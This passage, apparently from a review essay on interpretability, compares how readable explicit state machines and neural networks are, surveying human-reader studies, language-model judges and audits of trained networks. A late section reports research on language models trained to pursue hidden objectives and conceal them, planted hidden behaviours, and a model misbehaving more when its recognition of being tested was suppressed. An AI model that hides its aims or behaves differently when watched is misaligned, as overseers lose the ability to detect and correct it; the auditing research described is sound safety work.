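Some of the trade-off between readability and fidelity is provable. Every behaviour has a smallest state machine, and no extraction method can produce a smaller one without losing fidelity. If a network has learned an elaborate and partly wrong rule for email addresses, there may be no short, faithful state diagram of it. But this limit applies only to state machines, and other forms of description can be much shorter. The rearrangement task, for example, needs 1,025 states but only one line of instructions.

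The trade-off between accuracy and readability seems possible to improve, since widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. Omlin and Giles's machines were even more accurate than the networks they came from, because the process was simple and the networks had learned it imperfectly. The weight-sparse models, however, avoid much of the loss in accuracy by using far more computation. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce that computation, since many units in their models end up unused and their software doesn't yet fully exploit the zeros. But they say fundamental constraints will probably keep this kind of sparse network from ever matching the efficiency of dense ones.

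No one knows how far the frontier between capability and readability can move. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and their tasks were simple choices in Python. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020. They also think more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, better training methods would make the simple parts of a model easier to read but leave the rest as hard as before.

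## Experiments with human readers

Several groups of researchers have tested how well people can read explicit models, though mostly models other than ε-machines. Statistical complexity, measured in bits, and the size of a sparse circuit, measured in connections, do not measure how readable a model is to a person.

### Topics that predict well and read badly

Topic models come close to the claim of 2000 because they discover patterns in unlabelled text. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. Practitioners usually assumed that these lists were meaningful. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) tested this assumption in large user studies.

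In the *word intrusion* task, a reader sees a topic's five most probable words mixed in random order with an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. Most people would quickly pick out "invoice" from "goal, referee, invoice, striker, league, penalty". If the topic's words have nothing in common, readers can only guess, and will be right one time in six. In the *topic intrusion* task, a reader sees the title and an excerpt of a document alongside several topics, and picks the topic that doesn't belong to the document.

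The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They judged topics from three kinds of model, according to Mayhew's lecture slides *Reading Tea Leaves* (2013), which are named after the paper. Chang and colleagues compared the readers' success with held-out likelihood, the probability that a model gives to documents it hasn't seen. Models that predicted better tended to have less readable topics. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) reports that coherence fell as likelihood rose, and *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content with word frequency* (2012) also describes a negative correlation. Three kinds of model are too few to establish a general law, but they show that better prediction doesn't guarantee parts that mean more to people, even when the parts are explicit.

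Some of the difficulty may come from how topics are summarized. Readers see only a few words per topic, and the 2012 paper compares different ways of choosing those words for the same number of topics. Human guidance also helps. In *Interactive Topic Modeling with Anchor Words* (2019), readers found intruders more often in topics that users had shaped than in purely unsupervised ones, even when the readers had not shaped the topics themselves. But the users had partly decided which structure to look for, which pattern discovery is meant to avoid.

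Because readers are expensive, many researchers score topics automatically. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) challenges this practice and treats coherence as "an intangible sense, available to human readers". Even a score that uses readers' answers can mislead. For topic intrusion, Chang and colleagues proposed the *topic log odds*:

ln(model's probability for the true intruder / model's probability for the topic the reader picked).

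A reader who finds the intruder scores 0, and one who picks the wrong topic scores below 0. If the true intruder has probability 0.01 and the reader picks a topic whose probability is 0.4, the score is −3.7. If the model instead gives all topics nearly equal probabilities, and the wrong topic has probability 0.012, the same mistake scores −0.2. A model can therefore get a good score by giving its topics nearly equal probabilities. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) demonstrated this flaw using such a model.

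### What slows people down when they read rules

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured which kinds of complexity make rules hard to use. They recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them lists of if-then rules that recommended either meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The three tasks were to predict a recommendation, verify a given one, or decide whether changing one input would affect whether a recommendation was right.

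The table gives the estimated change in response time for correct answers, in seconds.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| one more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| one more term in each output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| one more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| concepts written into the rules instead of defined separately | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| one more repetition of each input | +1.9 | +0.9 |

New concepts slowed people down the most, and the effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. According to the text, length had a significant effect only for meals, but the evidence in the regression table is stronger for medicines. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, but the type of question did. People took longer to answer questions about a changed input and got them wrong more often. In the experiment on length, the odds of a correct answer were about 80 per cent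 lower for these questions than for simple prediction.

These findings are relevant to ε-machines because every causal state is a new concept. A reader of the Even Process diagram, for example, has to learn what A and B stand for. Lage and colleagues had expected separate definitions to save time, but the definitions slowed readers down. However, each defined concept appeared only twice in the rules, so readers had little chance to recover the time spent learning it, whereas someone who follows a state machine uses its states at every step.

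The accuracy result also comes from a narrow sample. Lage and colleagues analysed only 367 of the 900 recruits, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* therefore shows what slows people who can already do the task, and it may miss the point at which others give up. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) objects that complexity can also add value, which the experiment didn't take into account. That is a fair criticism of any advice to always prefer shorter rules, since a longer list may describe the system better, but it doesn't undermine the measured slowdown.

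### Clear models and unnoticed mistakes

A comparison between a readable and an unreadable model is hard to interpret if the two also make different predictions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem in four experiments, in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one deliberate exception, the same rounded predictions. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others. Within each group, half saw the model's coefficients and half saw a black box.

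Participants guessed each prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature formula made the smallest errors. Those who saw the eight-feature formula made the largest, larger even than people who saw no coefficients and had only ten practice examples to go on. Showing the coefficients therefore helped when there were two and hurt when there were eight, though eight is far fewer than a neural network has.

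The last two apartments tested whether participants noticed a bad prediction. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. Participants who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than those who couldn't, and the second experiment, which used lower prices, gave the same result. On ordinary apartments, participants followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box, although following either would have improved their estimates.

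Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the clear formula's disadvantage to information overload. People busy with coefficients may not notice that an apartment is unusual. The later experiments fit this explanation. When people made their own estimate before seeing the model, those with the clear formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. When a note pointed out the unusual apartments, the clear formula's disadvantage essentially disappeared.

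The participants were laypeople, and the model was a sum that anyone could compute. A trained auditor might do better. But the experiment distinguishes predicting what a model will do from noticing that it is wrong about the world, two abilities that are easy to confuse.

### Checking a claim about every case

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) used formal specifications of a robot's behaviour to test whether people can check such claims. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at every moment, or at some moment, within a period of time.

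The 62 participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plans that met it would lose, or no plan could meet it. For example, a specification might require a blue agent to avoid all red agents and reach the flag within 20 steps. An agent that does this and then stays at the flag meets the specification but doesn't win, because it also has to bring the flag home.

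People chose the right answer 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would give 33 per cent, and answering "valid" every time would give about 50 per cent, because half the specifications were valid. Participants leaned towards "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous kind of error in an audit. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped there.

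Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference to accuracy, though people preferred the English. So unfamiliar symbols can't explain most of the errors. Experience with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 experienced participants were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. More complex specifications weren't significantly harder, but the longest had only 49 symbols, so this is weak evidence about large models.

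Teaching hasn't solved the problem so far. In the follow-up study *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) report an average accuracy of 65 per cent. Participants who practised actively, with or without feedback, did no better than those who didn't.

Checking one case seems to be easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from Greenman and others, in which students and researchers familiar with a related logic decided whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants were right more often, though they too found mismatches harder to recognise than matches. The comparison is rough because they had more training and only two possible answers.

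Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that called such specifications interpretable. They found 25, and none had tested the claim on people other than the researchers involved. Shalizi and Crutchfield's claim about clarity was also untested.

Software can check an explicit model without a bias toward answering "valid". But a person still has to state the claim correctly, and the flag example shows how easy it is to leave out a requirement.

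### State diagrams as they grow

Software engineers have tested how well people understand diagrams that look more like ε-machines. UML statecharts are a standard way to draw a program's behaviour as states and transitions, often with conditions and actions attached. *Assessing the understandability of UML statechart diagrams with composite states* (Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier experiment and its replication, in which teachers and students answered questions about 20 diagrams. The features that most affected understanding included the number of simple states and transitions, and the activities and conditions written on the diagram. *The Impact of Structural Complexity on the Understandability of UML Statechart Diagrams* (Cruz-Lemus, Maes and colleagues) studies the effect of size and structure further.

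One remedy is to group related states into a composite state, which readers can treat as one unit. Cruz-Lemus and colleagues tested this in five experiments with students and professionals, using diagrams of 10 to 25 states. They drew a cash machine and a phone call, for example, both with and without composite states. In the combined results, grouping seemed to help people acquire knowledge from a diagram, but it was doubtful whether it improved understanding or memory. In a separate experiment, 38 students understood a flat diagram better than diagrams with one or two levels of nesting.

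These experiments are a reason for caution about dividing large machines into modules, since a division that preserves all the information can still give the reader more to keep track of. They don't directly test the modules that Boyd and colleagues derive, because those run side by side instead of nesting.

The evidence about checking is weaker. For each state of a machine, students in a programming course had to write an invariant, which is a statement that must be true whenever the machine is in that state. For example, "the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd" is an invariant of state B in the Even Process. *Visual Designing and Debugging of Deterministic Finite-State Machines in FSM* (2020) reports that verifying invariants by hand is trivial for toy machines but hard for slightly more complex ones, because students must repeat the work for every transition. This is a teacher's observation,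 not a controlled experiment. It is consistent with the number of transitions to check, which is three for the Even Process and can be 50 for a machine with 25 states and two symbols.

None of these studies goes beyond a few dozen states. No one has measured the size at which a state diagram stops being readable, and that size probably depends on how regular the diagram is.

### Units and features of networks

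Experimenters who study neural networks usually show people what makes one part of a network respond, then ask them to predict its response to something new. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units in nine image classifiers this way. A participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that weakly activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

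People shown natural images as examples were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and their training sets from 1 million to 400 million images, but neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to read. Units in the newest architectures were slightly harder to read than those in GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Synthetic images designed to activate a unit as strongly as possible helped people less than natural ones in every model.

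The 80 per cent figure overstates how readable the networks are, because the two new images were among the most extreme for that unit in the collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced them with images from around the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell close to chance. They checked that a unit's activations formed a single smooth distribution, so the milder images probably didn't involve a separate behaviour. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly, but little about how it responds to other images.

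The study also assumes that single units are the right parts to examine. If a network spreads a feature over many units, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, directions in its activation space may be readable even when single units are not. Larger networks also have more units to read, even if each unit is as readable as one in a smaller network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

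Sparse autoencoders are meant to supply more readable parts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the intrusion task to 56 features of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million weights. Readers saw five short texts. Four activated the feature and had the relevant words highlighted, while the fifth, the intruder, did not activate it and had random words highlighted. People found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing, and 78 per cent of the time when the texts were those that activated the feature most strongly. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven.

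Many features of a small language model therefore mean something to a person. But the readers were Paulo and Belrose, who knew how such features tend to behave. They usually saw 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature, so the standard error of a single feature's score is around 12 points. The random highlighting may also have helped them, because a reader who doesn't understand the feature can still reject a text whose marked words make no sense together.

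### Language models as judges

An autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features, far too many for people to read, so researchers increasingly ask another language model to read them. Paulo and Belrose gave their task to several models. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores and were usually lower. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was right only 27 per cent of the time. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human readers' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one reader's and 0.69 with the other's, so a model's agreement with people depends on who the readers are as well as on the model.

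Two studies from 2026 report similar agreement on small samples. In *C²R* (2026), three people predicted when each of 30 features would be active, and GPT-5-mini matched 97.3 per cent of their predictions, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. A high match rate is easy to reach if most cases are obvious, and the few hard cases may be the ones that separate clear features from unclear ones.

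In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of an automated system's interpretations of 40 features. One researcher's pass-or-fail decisions matched the system's on 38 features, and the other's matched on 37. The researchers agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent of features, compared with about 57 per cent expected by chance given their pass rates. Agreement fell to 70 per cent when they had to label how what activates a feature relates to what it does. A plausible interpretation can still be wrong, though, and people in the capture-the-flag experiment were too ready to approve what they read.

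Judges can also respond to irrelevant cues, and tests can contain errors, neither of which would show up in a comparison of average scores. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined how a language model judged features of a protein model in an intruder test. The judge's accuracy was 28 per cent when the intruder came first in the list and 40 per cent when it came last. The way the test marked active positions added about 3 points, and a simple rule based on which amino acids were present outperformed the judge. In 5.8 per cent of the trials, the supposed intruder also activated the feature.

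Some validations involve almost no human judgment. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares a model's verdicts with those of a rule-based classifier, whose thresholds the researchers checked by inspecting samples. It uses only features that pass all three of the classifier's criteria or fail all three, which excludes borderline cases. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) calls its features interpretable because automated scores reached about 0.75. One of the explanations covers conversational and narrative fragments, idioms, filler words, and references to people, places and actions. That description would fit much of ordinary English, so it gives a reader little idea of what the feature encodes.

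Model judges are useful for ranking many features if someone has first compared their judgments with people's on the same task. They can't show whether people would find a network baffling, because a model might detect a pattern that no person would see, or miss one that people find obvious.

### The missing comparison

The table sorts the main results by the three tests of readability.

| Test | Explicit models | Networks |
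|---|---|---|
| Simulate | easier than a black box with two visible coefficients, harder with eight | about 80% right on a unit's response to extreme images (chance 50%) |
| Locate | no direct test | 65% right on which text doesn't activate a feature (chance 20%) |
| Check | 45% and 65% right on formal specifications | no test |

The two columns aren't comparable, because the people, tasks and models all differ. In the network experiments, readers also start with a part and work out what it responds to. Finding the part that responds to a given regularity is harder if there are thousands of parts to search. None of these studies compares an ε-machine with a network trained on the same data.

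Such an experiment could borrow the design of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. The experimenters would choose several processes with between 2 and 100 causal states, then infer a machine from a record of each process and train a network on the same record. They would keep the pairs whose predictions agree after rounding, so that only the presentation differs. One group of readers would get the state diagram, a second would get the network with its weights and a display of its activations, a third would get the same material as the second plus probes and labelled features, and a fourth would see only inputs and outputs. Half the readers in each group would have training in automata or in the study of networks, and none would have designed the materials.

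Each reader would do three kinds of task:

- *Simulate:* give the probability of the next symbol after a sequence.
- *Locate:* point to what stores a regularity, and predict how the output changes when someone alters that part.
- *Check:* decide whether a claim holds for all sequences, and give a counterexample if it doesn't.

Half the claims should be false, and some of those should fail only on rare sequences. For the Even Process, one false claim could be that a 0 is never followed by more than twenty 1s in a row. This fails after only one 0 in 2,048, so people who test a black box will probably believe it. People who read the diagram can refute it at once, because the loop from A to B and back can repeat any number of times. Requiring a counterexample would also reveal readers who approve every claim.

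If each reader answered one question, detecting a difference between 65 and 80 per cent accuracy would take about 135 readers per group. The most informative result would be how the gap in accuracy changes with the number of states. If the diagram's advantage disappears at 20 states, the claim made in 2000 holds only for small machines. If readers with probes and labelled features do as well as those with diagrams, people found networks hard to understand largely because they lacked the right tools.

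## Real data and audits of deployed systems

Most of the explicit models discussed so far came from artificial sources with known states. Researchers have also inferred ε-machines from real data, and Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi list applications in ecology, chemistry, neuroscience, finance and the Earth sciences. In each case, the analyst had to discard much of the data before inferring any states.

### Fly brains under anaesthesia

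Muñoz, Leung and colleagues (2019), in *General anaesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures*, compared the brain signals of 13 fruit flies when awake and under anaesthesia. A 16-electrode probe measured voltages across about half the brain, and the differences between neighbouring electrodes gave 15 channels. Each channel had 18 seconds of data per condition, at 1,000 measurements per second.

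CSSR needs discrete symbols, so the researchers coded each voltage as 1 if it was above the recording's median and 0 otherwise. This discards the size of each fluctuation. They also analysed each channel separately, which discards the relations between brain regions. They then ran CSSR with windows of 2 to 11 symbols and obtained 3,900 machines.

In one example with a window of three symbols, the machine for the anaesthetised fly had a statistical complexity of 1.88 bits and the machine for the awake fly had 2.96 bits. Three binary symbols allow at most eight states, whose entropy can't exceed 3 bits, so the awake machine was almost at the limit. It had a separate state for nearly every three-symbol sequence, so its complexity reflects the choice of window length as much as the fly's brain.

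Muñoz and colleagues first compared the diagrams by eye, which they say "quickly becomes impractical" with so many machines. Large windows also produced machines with too many states to compare. They therefore reduced each machine to its statistical complexity, which made the comparison possible but discarded the diagram.

With windows of two symbols, complexity was higher under anaesthesia. As the windows got longer, it became lower under anaesthesia, as expected, and the difference grew. This dependence on window length was statistically strong (p ≈ 0.0001). The evidence about particular brain regions is weaker, because it comes from testing 150 combinations of channel and window length without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the tests were independent and anaesthesia had no effect, seven or eight would appear significant by chance.

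The complexity was still rising at 11 symbols in both conditions, so the machines hadn't captured all of the signal's memory. There are 2,048 possible windows of that length, and a record of 18,000 symbols contains each one about nine times on average, so some of the rise may be noise, although the awake and anaesthetised records were equally long. The machines are useful for telling the two conditions apart, but these results don't justify reading their states as states of the fly's brain.

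### Twitter users as small machines

Darmon, Sylvester and colleagues (2013), in *Predictability of User Behavior in Social Media*, fitted an explicit model and a network to the same records. They recorded whether each of 3,000 active Twitter users tweeted in each ten-minute daytime window over 49 days. They left out the content of the tweets and everything the user had read. They used CSSR to infer an ε-machine for each user from the first 45 days, and trained an echo state network, a reservoir computer, with 128 hidden units on the same days. Both models predicted the last four days, one window at a time.

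| States in the machine | Users | Share | Typical meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 383 | 12.8% | no memory, like tossing a biased coin |
| 2 | 1,765 | 58.8% | active or passive |
| 3 | 132 | 4.4% | active, pausing or at rest |
| 4 | 100 | 3.3% | as above, with one more intermediate state |

The other 620 users had machines of other forms. A reader can easily simulate the two-state machine, because a tweet puts the user in the active state and a silent window puts them in the passive one. The method found no structure beyond this for well over half of the users.

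The network predicted about as well as the explicit model, so choosing the readable model sacrificed little accuracy here. Darmon and colleagues measured how far each model improved on always guessing the user's more common behaviour, and the two improvements were very strongly correlated across users. Most of the improvement came from users who tweeted in more than a fifth of the windows, since always guessing silence already works well for the rest.

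The explicit models outperformed the network most where they were hardest to read. For the 20 users with the largest leads, the models' average statistical complexity was 3.99 bits, equivalent to about 16 equally common states. These users followed regular daily patterns, while the network did best on users whose behaviour changed between the training and test periods. However, some of the 20 leads will owe something to chance, because they were the most extreme of 3,000 cases and the smallest was about 18 of 384 test windows.

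In a further experiment, Darmon and colleagues flipped a share of the bits in each record, turning tweets into silence and silence into tweets. When they flipped more than half, the machines' accuracy varied widely between users. Because the models are readable, one can work out why from two probabilities in a two-state diagram. Suppose the passive state usually leads to more silence. If the active state leads to another tweet with probability 0.6, the machine always predicts that the current behavior will continue, which works equally well on a fully reversed record. If that probability is 0.4, the machine predicts silence in both states, so it is wrong on the reversed record exactly as often as it was right on the original.

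### Turbulence, Jupiter and the weather

Different places in a flowing fluid have different histories, so *DisCo* (Rupe, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives each point its own past. This past lightcone contains all earlier values near enough to have influenced the point, and the future lightcone contains everything the point can still influence. Two points are in the same *local causal state* if their past lightcones give the same probabilities for their future lightcones.

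On a flat grid where influence spreads one cell per time step, a lightcone that reaches three steps back contains

1² + 3² + 5² + 7² = 84

numbers. One that reaches 14 steps back contains 4,495. Such long lists of real numbers never repeat exactly, so they can't be counted as they stand. Rupe and colleagues therefore sorted the past lightcones into K clusters of similar ones, did the same for the future lightcones, and counted which past clusters preceded which future clusters. They merged past clusters whose futures a statistical test couldn't distinguish. The number of states can't exceed K, which the analyst chooses.

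In the resulting picture, each point has the colour of its state. For a simulation of two-dimensional turbulence with K = 4, the analysts first dropped the sign of the rotation so that clockwise and anticlockwise vortices would look alike. The vortices then stood out against a uniform background, including some that two standard methods had missed. On video of Jupiter's clouds, the boundaries between states followed the jet streams, and the states picked out a chain of small vortices, though they captured the Great Red Spot less cleanly.

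Nobody can say how accurate these pictures are, because there is no ground truth to compare them with. Rupe and colleagues point out that even a vortex has no generally accepted rigorous definition. They also report that essentially all settings gave a physically valid decomposition. They see this as a strength, since different settings show structure at different scales, but it also means that hardly any result could have counted against the method. When they tried another common clustering algorithm, however, no choice of settings separated the vortices from the rest of the flow.

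Weather was harder for the method to analyse. The largest run turned 580 gigabytes of simulated climate data into 89.5 terabytes of lightcones and processed them in 6.6 minutes on 1,024 computers. The resulting pictures showed signs of cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air), but the method couldn't yet mark either reliably. The run used only water vapour and short lightcones, which show little of a hurricane's rotation. Even where the method worked, each state it found was a set of similar lightcones that a person still had to name.

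### Who chooses the symbols

In all of these studies, somebody had to choose symbols or clusters before the algorithm could find states. In *Simulating and Reconstructing Neurodynamics with Epsilon-Automata Applied to Electroencephalography (EEG) Microstate Sequences*, Nehaniv and Antonova (2017) reduce the electrical field over the human scalp to four letters, which stand for patterns that together account for about 79 per cent of the variance. They note that an analyst can record a letter at fixed intervals or only when the letter changes. In the second kind of record no letter normally follows itself, so the two records give different machines for the same brain.

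*Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* (2024) describes the ε-machine as an intrinsic property of a process, robust to changes in measurement. This is true of changes that keep all the information, such as a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not of a split at the median. As in Kolen's example, the uniqueness theorem applies only once somebody has chosen the symbols, and in real applications that choice is often the least certain step.

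### Three objects of an audit

Someone who audits a trained network may have an explicit model in hand and still be unsure what it describes. There are three possibilities:

| What the model describes | Question it can answer | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| the data | What does the source do? | a long enough record of the source |
| the network's behaviour | What will the network output? | comparisons with the network on the inputs that matter |
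| the network's mechanism | What happens if someone changes a part? | experiments that change parts |

Inferring a clear machine from data does not show what a network trained on the same data has learned. The network may have learned the structure imperfectly, or learned something else that gives similar predictions. Marzen and Crutchfield's trained networks, for example, fell short of the best possible accuracy on processes with two to four states.

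A network can also learn the rules used to label its training data rather than the thing being labelled. Rupe and colleagues discuss networks trained to detect extreme weather using labels produced by a program with hand-written rules. One network matched the labels more than 97 per cent of the time. They note that it was essentially reproducing the program's output, and that no one knows how to train a network to disagree with the program only where the program is wrong. An explicit model of that network would mostly describe the program's rules.

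Inferring a mechanism from behaviour is no safer. The counting transformer described earlier has the same outputs as a state machine but a different mechanism. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi point out more generally that observations alone usually can't identify the hidden states behind a sequence, although they can identify its predictive states. To find out whether deleting a component will remove a behaviour, an auditor has to delete it and test the model.

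### A worked audit

The Even Process is simple enough to audit in full. As an earlier section showed, a reader can verify from the diagram that every completed run of 1s has even length, in strings of any length, because the odd state B has no arrow for a 0.

In a similar example from *The Computational Structure of Spike Trains*, Haslinger, Klinkner and Shalizi (2010) simulated a nerve cell that can't fire for five milliseconds after each spike. Its machine has six states. Only one has an arrow for a spike, and the other five form a chain that leads back to it. A reader can see at once that at least five silent milliseconds separate any two spikes.

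These arguments are proofs about the machines. If an analyst inferred the machine from data, a missing arrow means only that the symbol never appeared in that state. In the CSSR run described earlier, a 1 followed the odd state in all 1,655 cases. If the true probability of a 0 there were 0.18 per cent, that many cases would still include no 0s about one time in twenty. The data therefore support only an upper limit of about one in 550 on the probability of a 0, even though the diagram shows it as impossible.

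Suppose the auditor has a network instead. In the odd state, the one-unit network from an earlier section assigns a probability of about two in a billion to a 0. A logistic output is never exactly zero, so the strict claim is false for this network and for any other network with a logistic output. The auditor has to weaken the claim, for example to "after every odd run, the probability of a 0 is below one in a million".

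Even that version has a short proof for the one-unit network. The unit is always exactly 0 or 1, so checking both cases covers every possible past. This proof depends on the mechanism and works because the network is tiny. For a larger network with continuous activations, the auditor will usually have to rely on tests instead.

Tests can miss rare failures. A network might track parity correctly until a run reaches thirty 1s, then lose it. In the real process, only one 0 in 32,768 is followed by a run that long. A test sequence of 10,000 symbols contains about 3,300 zeros, so there is roughly a 90 per cent chance that it includes no such run and the test misses the fault. Testing every case doesn't work either. About 12.6 billion strings of exactly 50 symbols start in state A and end in the odd state, and testing them all would not show how the network handles strings of 51. An auditor can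 check for this kind of failure by trying long runs, but only after thinking of the possibility.

### Proofs about an extracted machine

Extraction seems to offer a way out, since a computer can check every arrow of an extracted machine. The result applies to the network only as far as the two agree. If the machine never breaks a rule, and the two disagree on a share d of the strings in some collection, then

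share of strings on which the network breaks the rule ≤ 0 + d.

For Omlin and Giles's smallest machines, d was roughly 4.6 per cent on strings of 100 symbols, so even if we proved that such a machine always follows a rule, the network could still break the rule on that share of strings.

Usually the auditor has to estimate d as well. If the auditor finds no disagreement on 3,000 random strings, d is below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But testing the network directly on 3,000 random strings and finding no violations would give the same bound on how often it breaks the rule, so for a single rule, a proof about the machine adds nothing.

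The machine does help when there are many rules, because one comparison between it and the network bounds the violations of every rule about their outputs, including rules nobody had thought of at the time. The bound is much stronger if the match is exact, as when the splitting method Blair and Pollack used stops without rounding. The machine can also suggest strings worth trying on the network.

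The bound holds only for strings drawn in the same way as the test strings, so it does not cover inputs from a user who searches for failures. Even a low rate of disagreement also adds up over long inputs. If the network and the machine disagree with a probability of 0.1 per cent at each step, independently of the earlier steps, they will disagree at least once in 63 per cent of strings of 1,000 symbols.

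### Does the network track the right states?

An auditor who knows the true states can test a network against them without extracting anything from it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues developed such tests in their 2024 paper *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* for settings where a finite-state machine describes what is possible, including street navigation and the board game Othello.

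The usual check is whether the network's next move is legal. The Even Process shows how weak that is. A network that always outputs 1 never makes an illegal move, because a 1 may follow any past, yet it has learned nothing about parity. Vafa and colleagues compare pairs of pasts instead:

- *Compression:* if two pasts lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. After 0 and after 011, for example, it should treat every continuation alike.
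- *Distinction:* if two pasts lead to different states, the network should allow some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. After 0 another 0 is legal, but after 01 it isn't.

The network that always outputs 1 passes the compression test but fails the distinction test, while a network that treats every past as unique would fail the compression test. Both tests compare pasts as the definition of causal states does, but by which continuations are possible rather than by how probable each one is. Because networks give almost every continuation some probability, the tester has to choose a threshold below which a continuation counts as impossible.

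The navigation test used transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks' directions were almost always legal, and a probe could usually read the current location from the activations. But networks trained on efficient routes did badly on both new tests. The street map reconstructed from one network's directions contained streets that don't exist, some with physically impossible orientations. The weakness also affected route-finding, where forced detours at a rate of only 1 per cent cut the share of successful trips from nearly all to about two thirds. A network trained on random walks did much better on the tests, probably because its data covered many more ways of reaching each intersection.

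Vafa and other colleagues followed this up in 2025 with *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the orbits well. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

These results are consistent with the refinement theorem, which covers only perfect predictors. Most of the networks' errors were on sequences that rarely occurred in their data, so a network could have a low average error and still have a badly wrong map. The tests require a known machine, so they can't be applied directly to open-ended text.

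### What access to a network's internals adds

For language models, researchers have instead trained a model to keep a secret and asked auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue whatever is rated highly by reward models, the networks that score answers during training, even where those ratings are mistaken. The language model also learned not to admit this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model.

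Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. One of the successful teams used a sparse autoencoder, but the training data also included documents that described the reward models' mistakes outright. The game therefore shows the value of having weights and data together, but not how much each contributed. It was also a very small experiment, with only one team in the restricted condition.

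A later benchmark, *AuditBench* (2026), gives a less favourable picture of tools that read a model's internals. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built it from 56 language models with planted hidden behaviours of 14 kinds. They gave an automated investigator different sets of tools and counted how often it identified the behaviour. Tools that read internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only questioned the model, using varied prompts written by another model. Some tools that worked well on their own helped the investigator little. Planted behaviours may be easier to bring out by questioning than ones that arise in ordinary training, so this ranking may not hold for the latter.

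Internal evidence has a clearer advantage when a model might behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a pre-release check for this. Researchers suppressed internal representations connected with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios. Questioning the model could hardly have shown this, because every question is itself part of a test. Suppressing these representations might also disturb the model in unrelated ways, so the result is stronger evidence if changes along random directions don't have the same effect.

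Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures, such as training on human feedback and searching for harmful outputs, aren't robust to a model that deliberately hides its aims. They say it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals are suitable or sufficient for such failures. They also list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk, which fits the earlier experiments in which readers tended to approve specifications that allowed a loss.

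### Should important decisions use readable models?

Rudin would avoid the difficulty of auditing networks by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Her 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, mainly criticises the practice of keeping an unreadable model and adding a simpler one to explain it. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model, but if it agrees in only 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. The extracted machines had the same fidelity error, but here it affects decisions about bail or credit.

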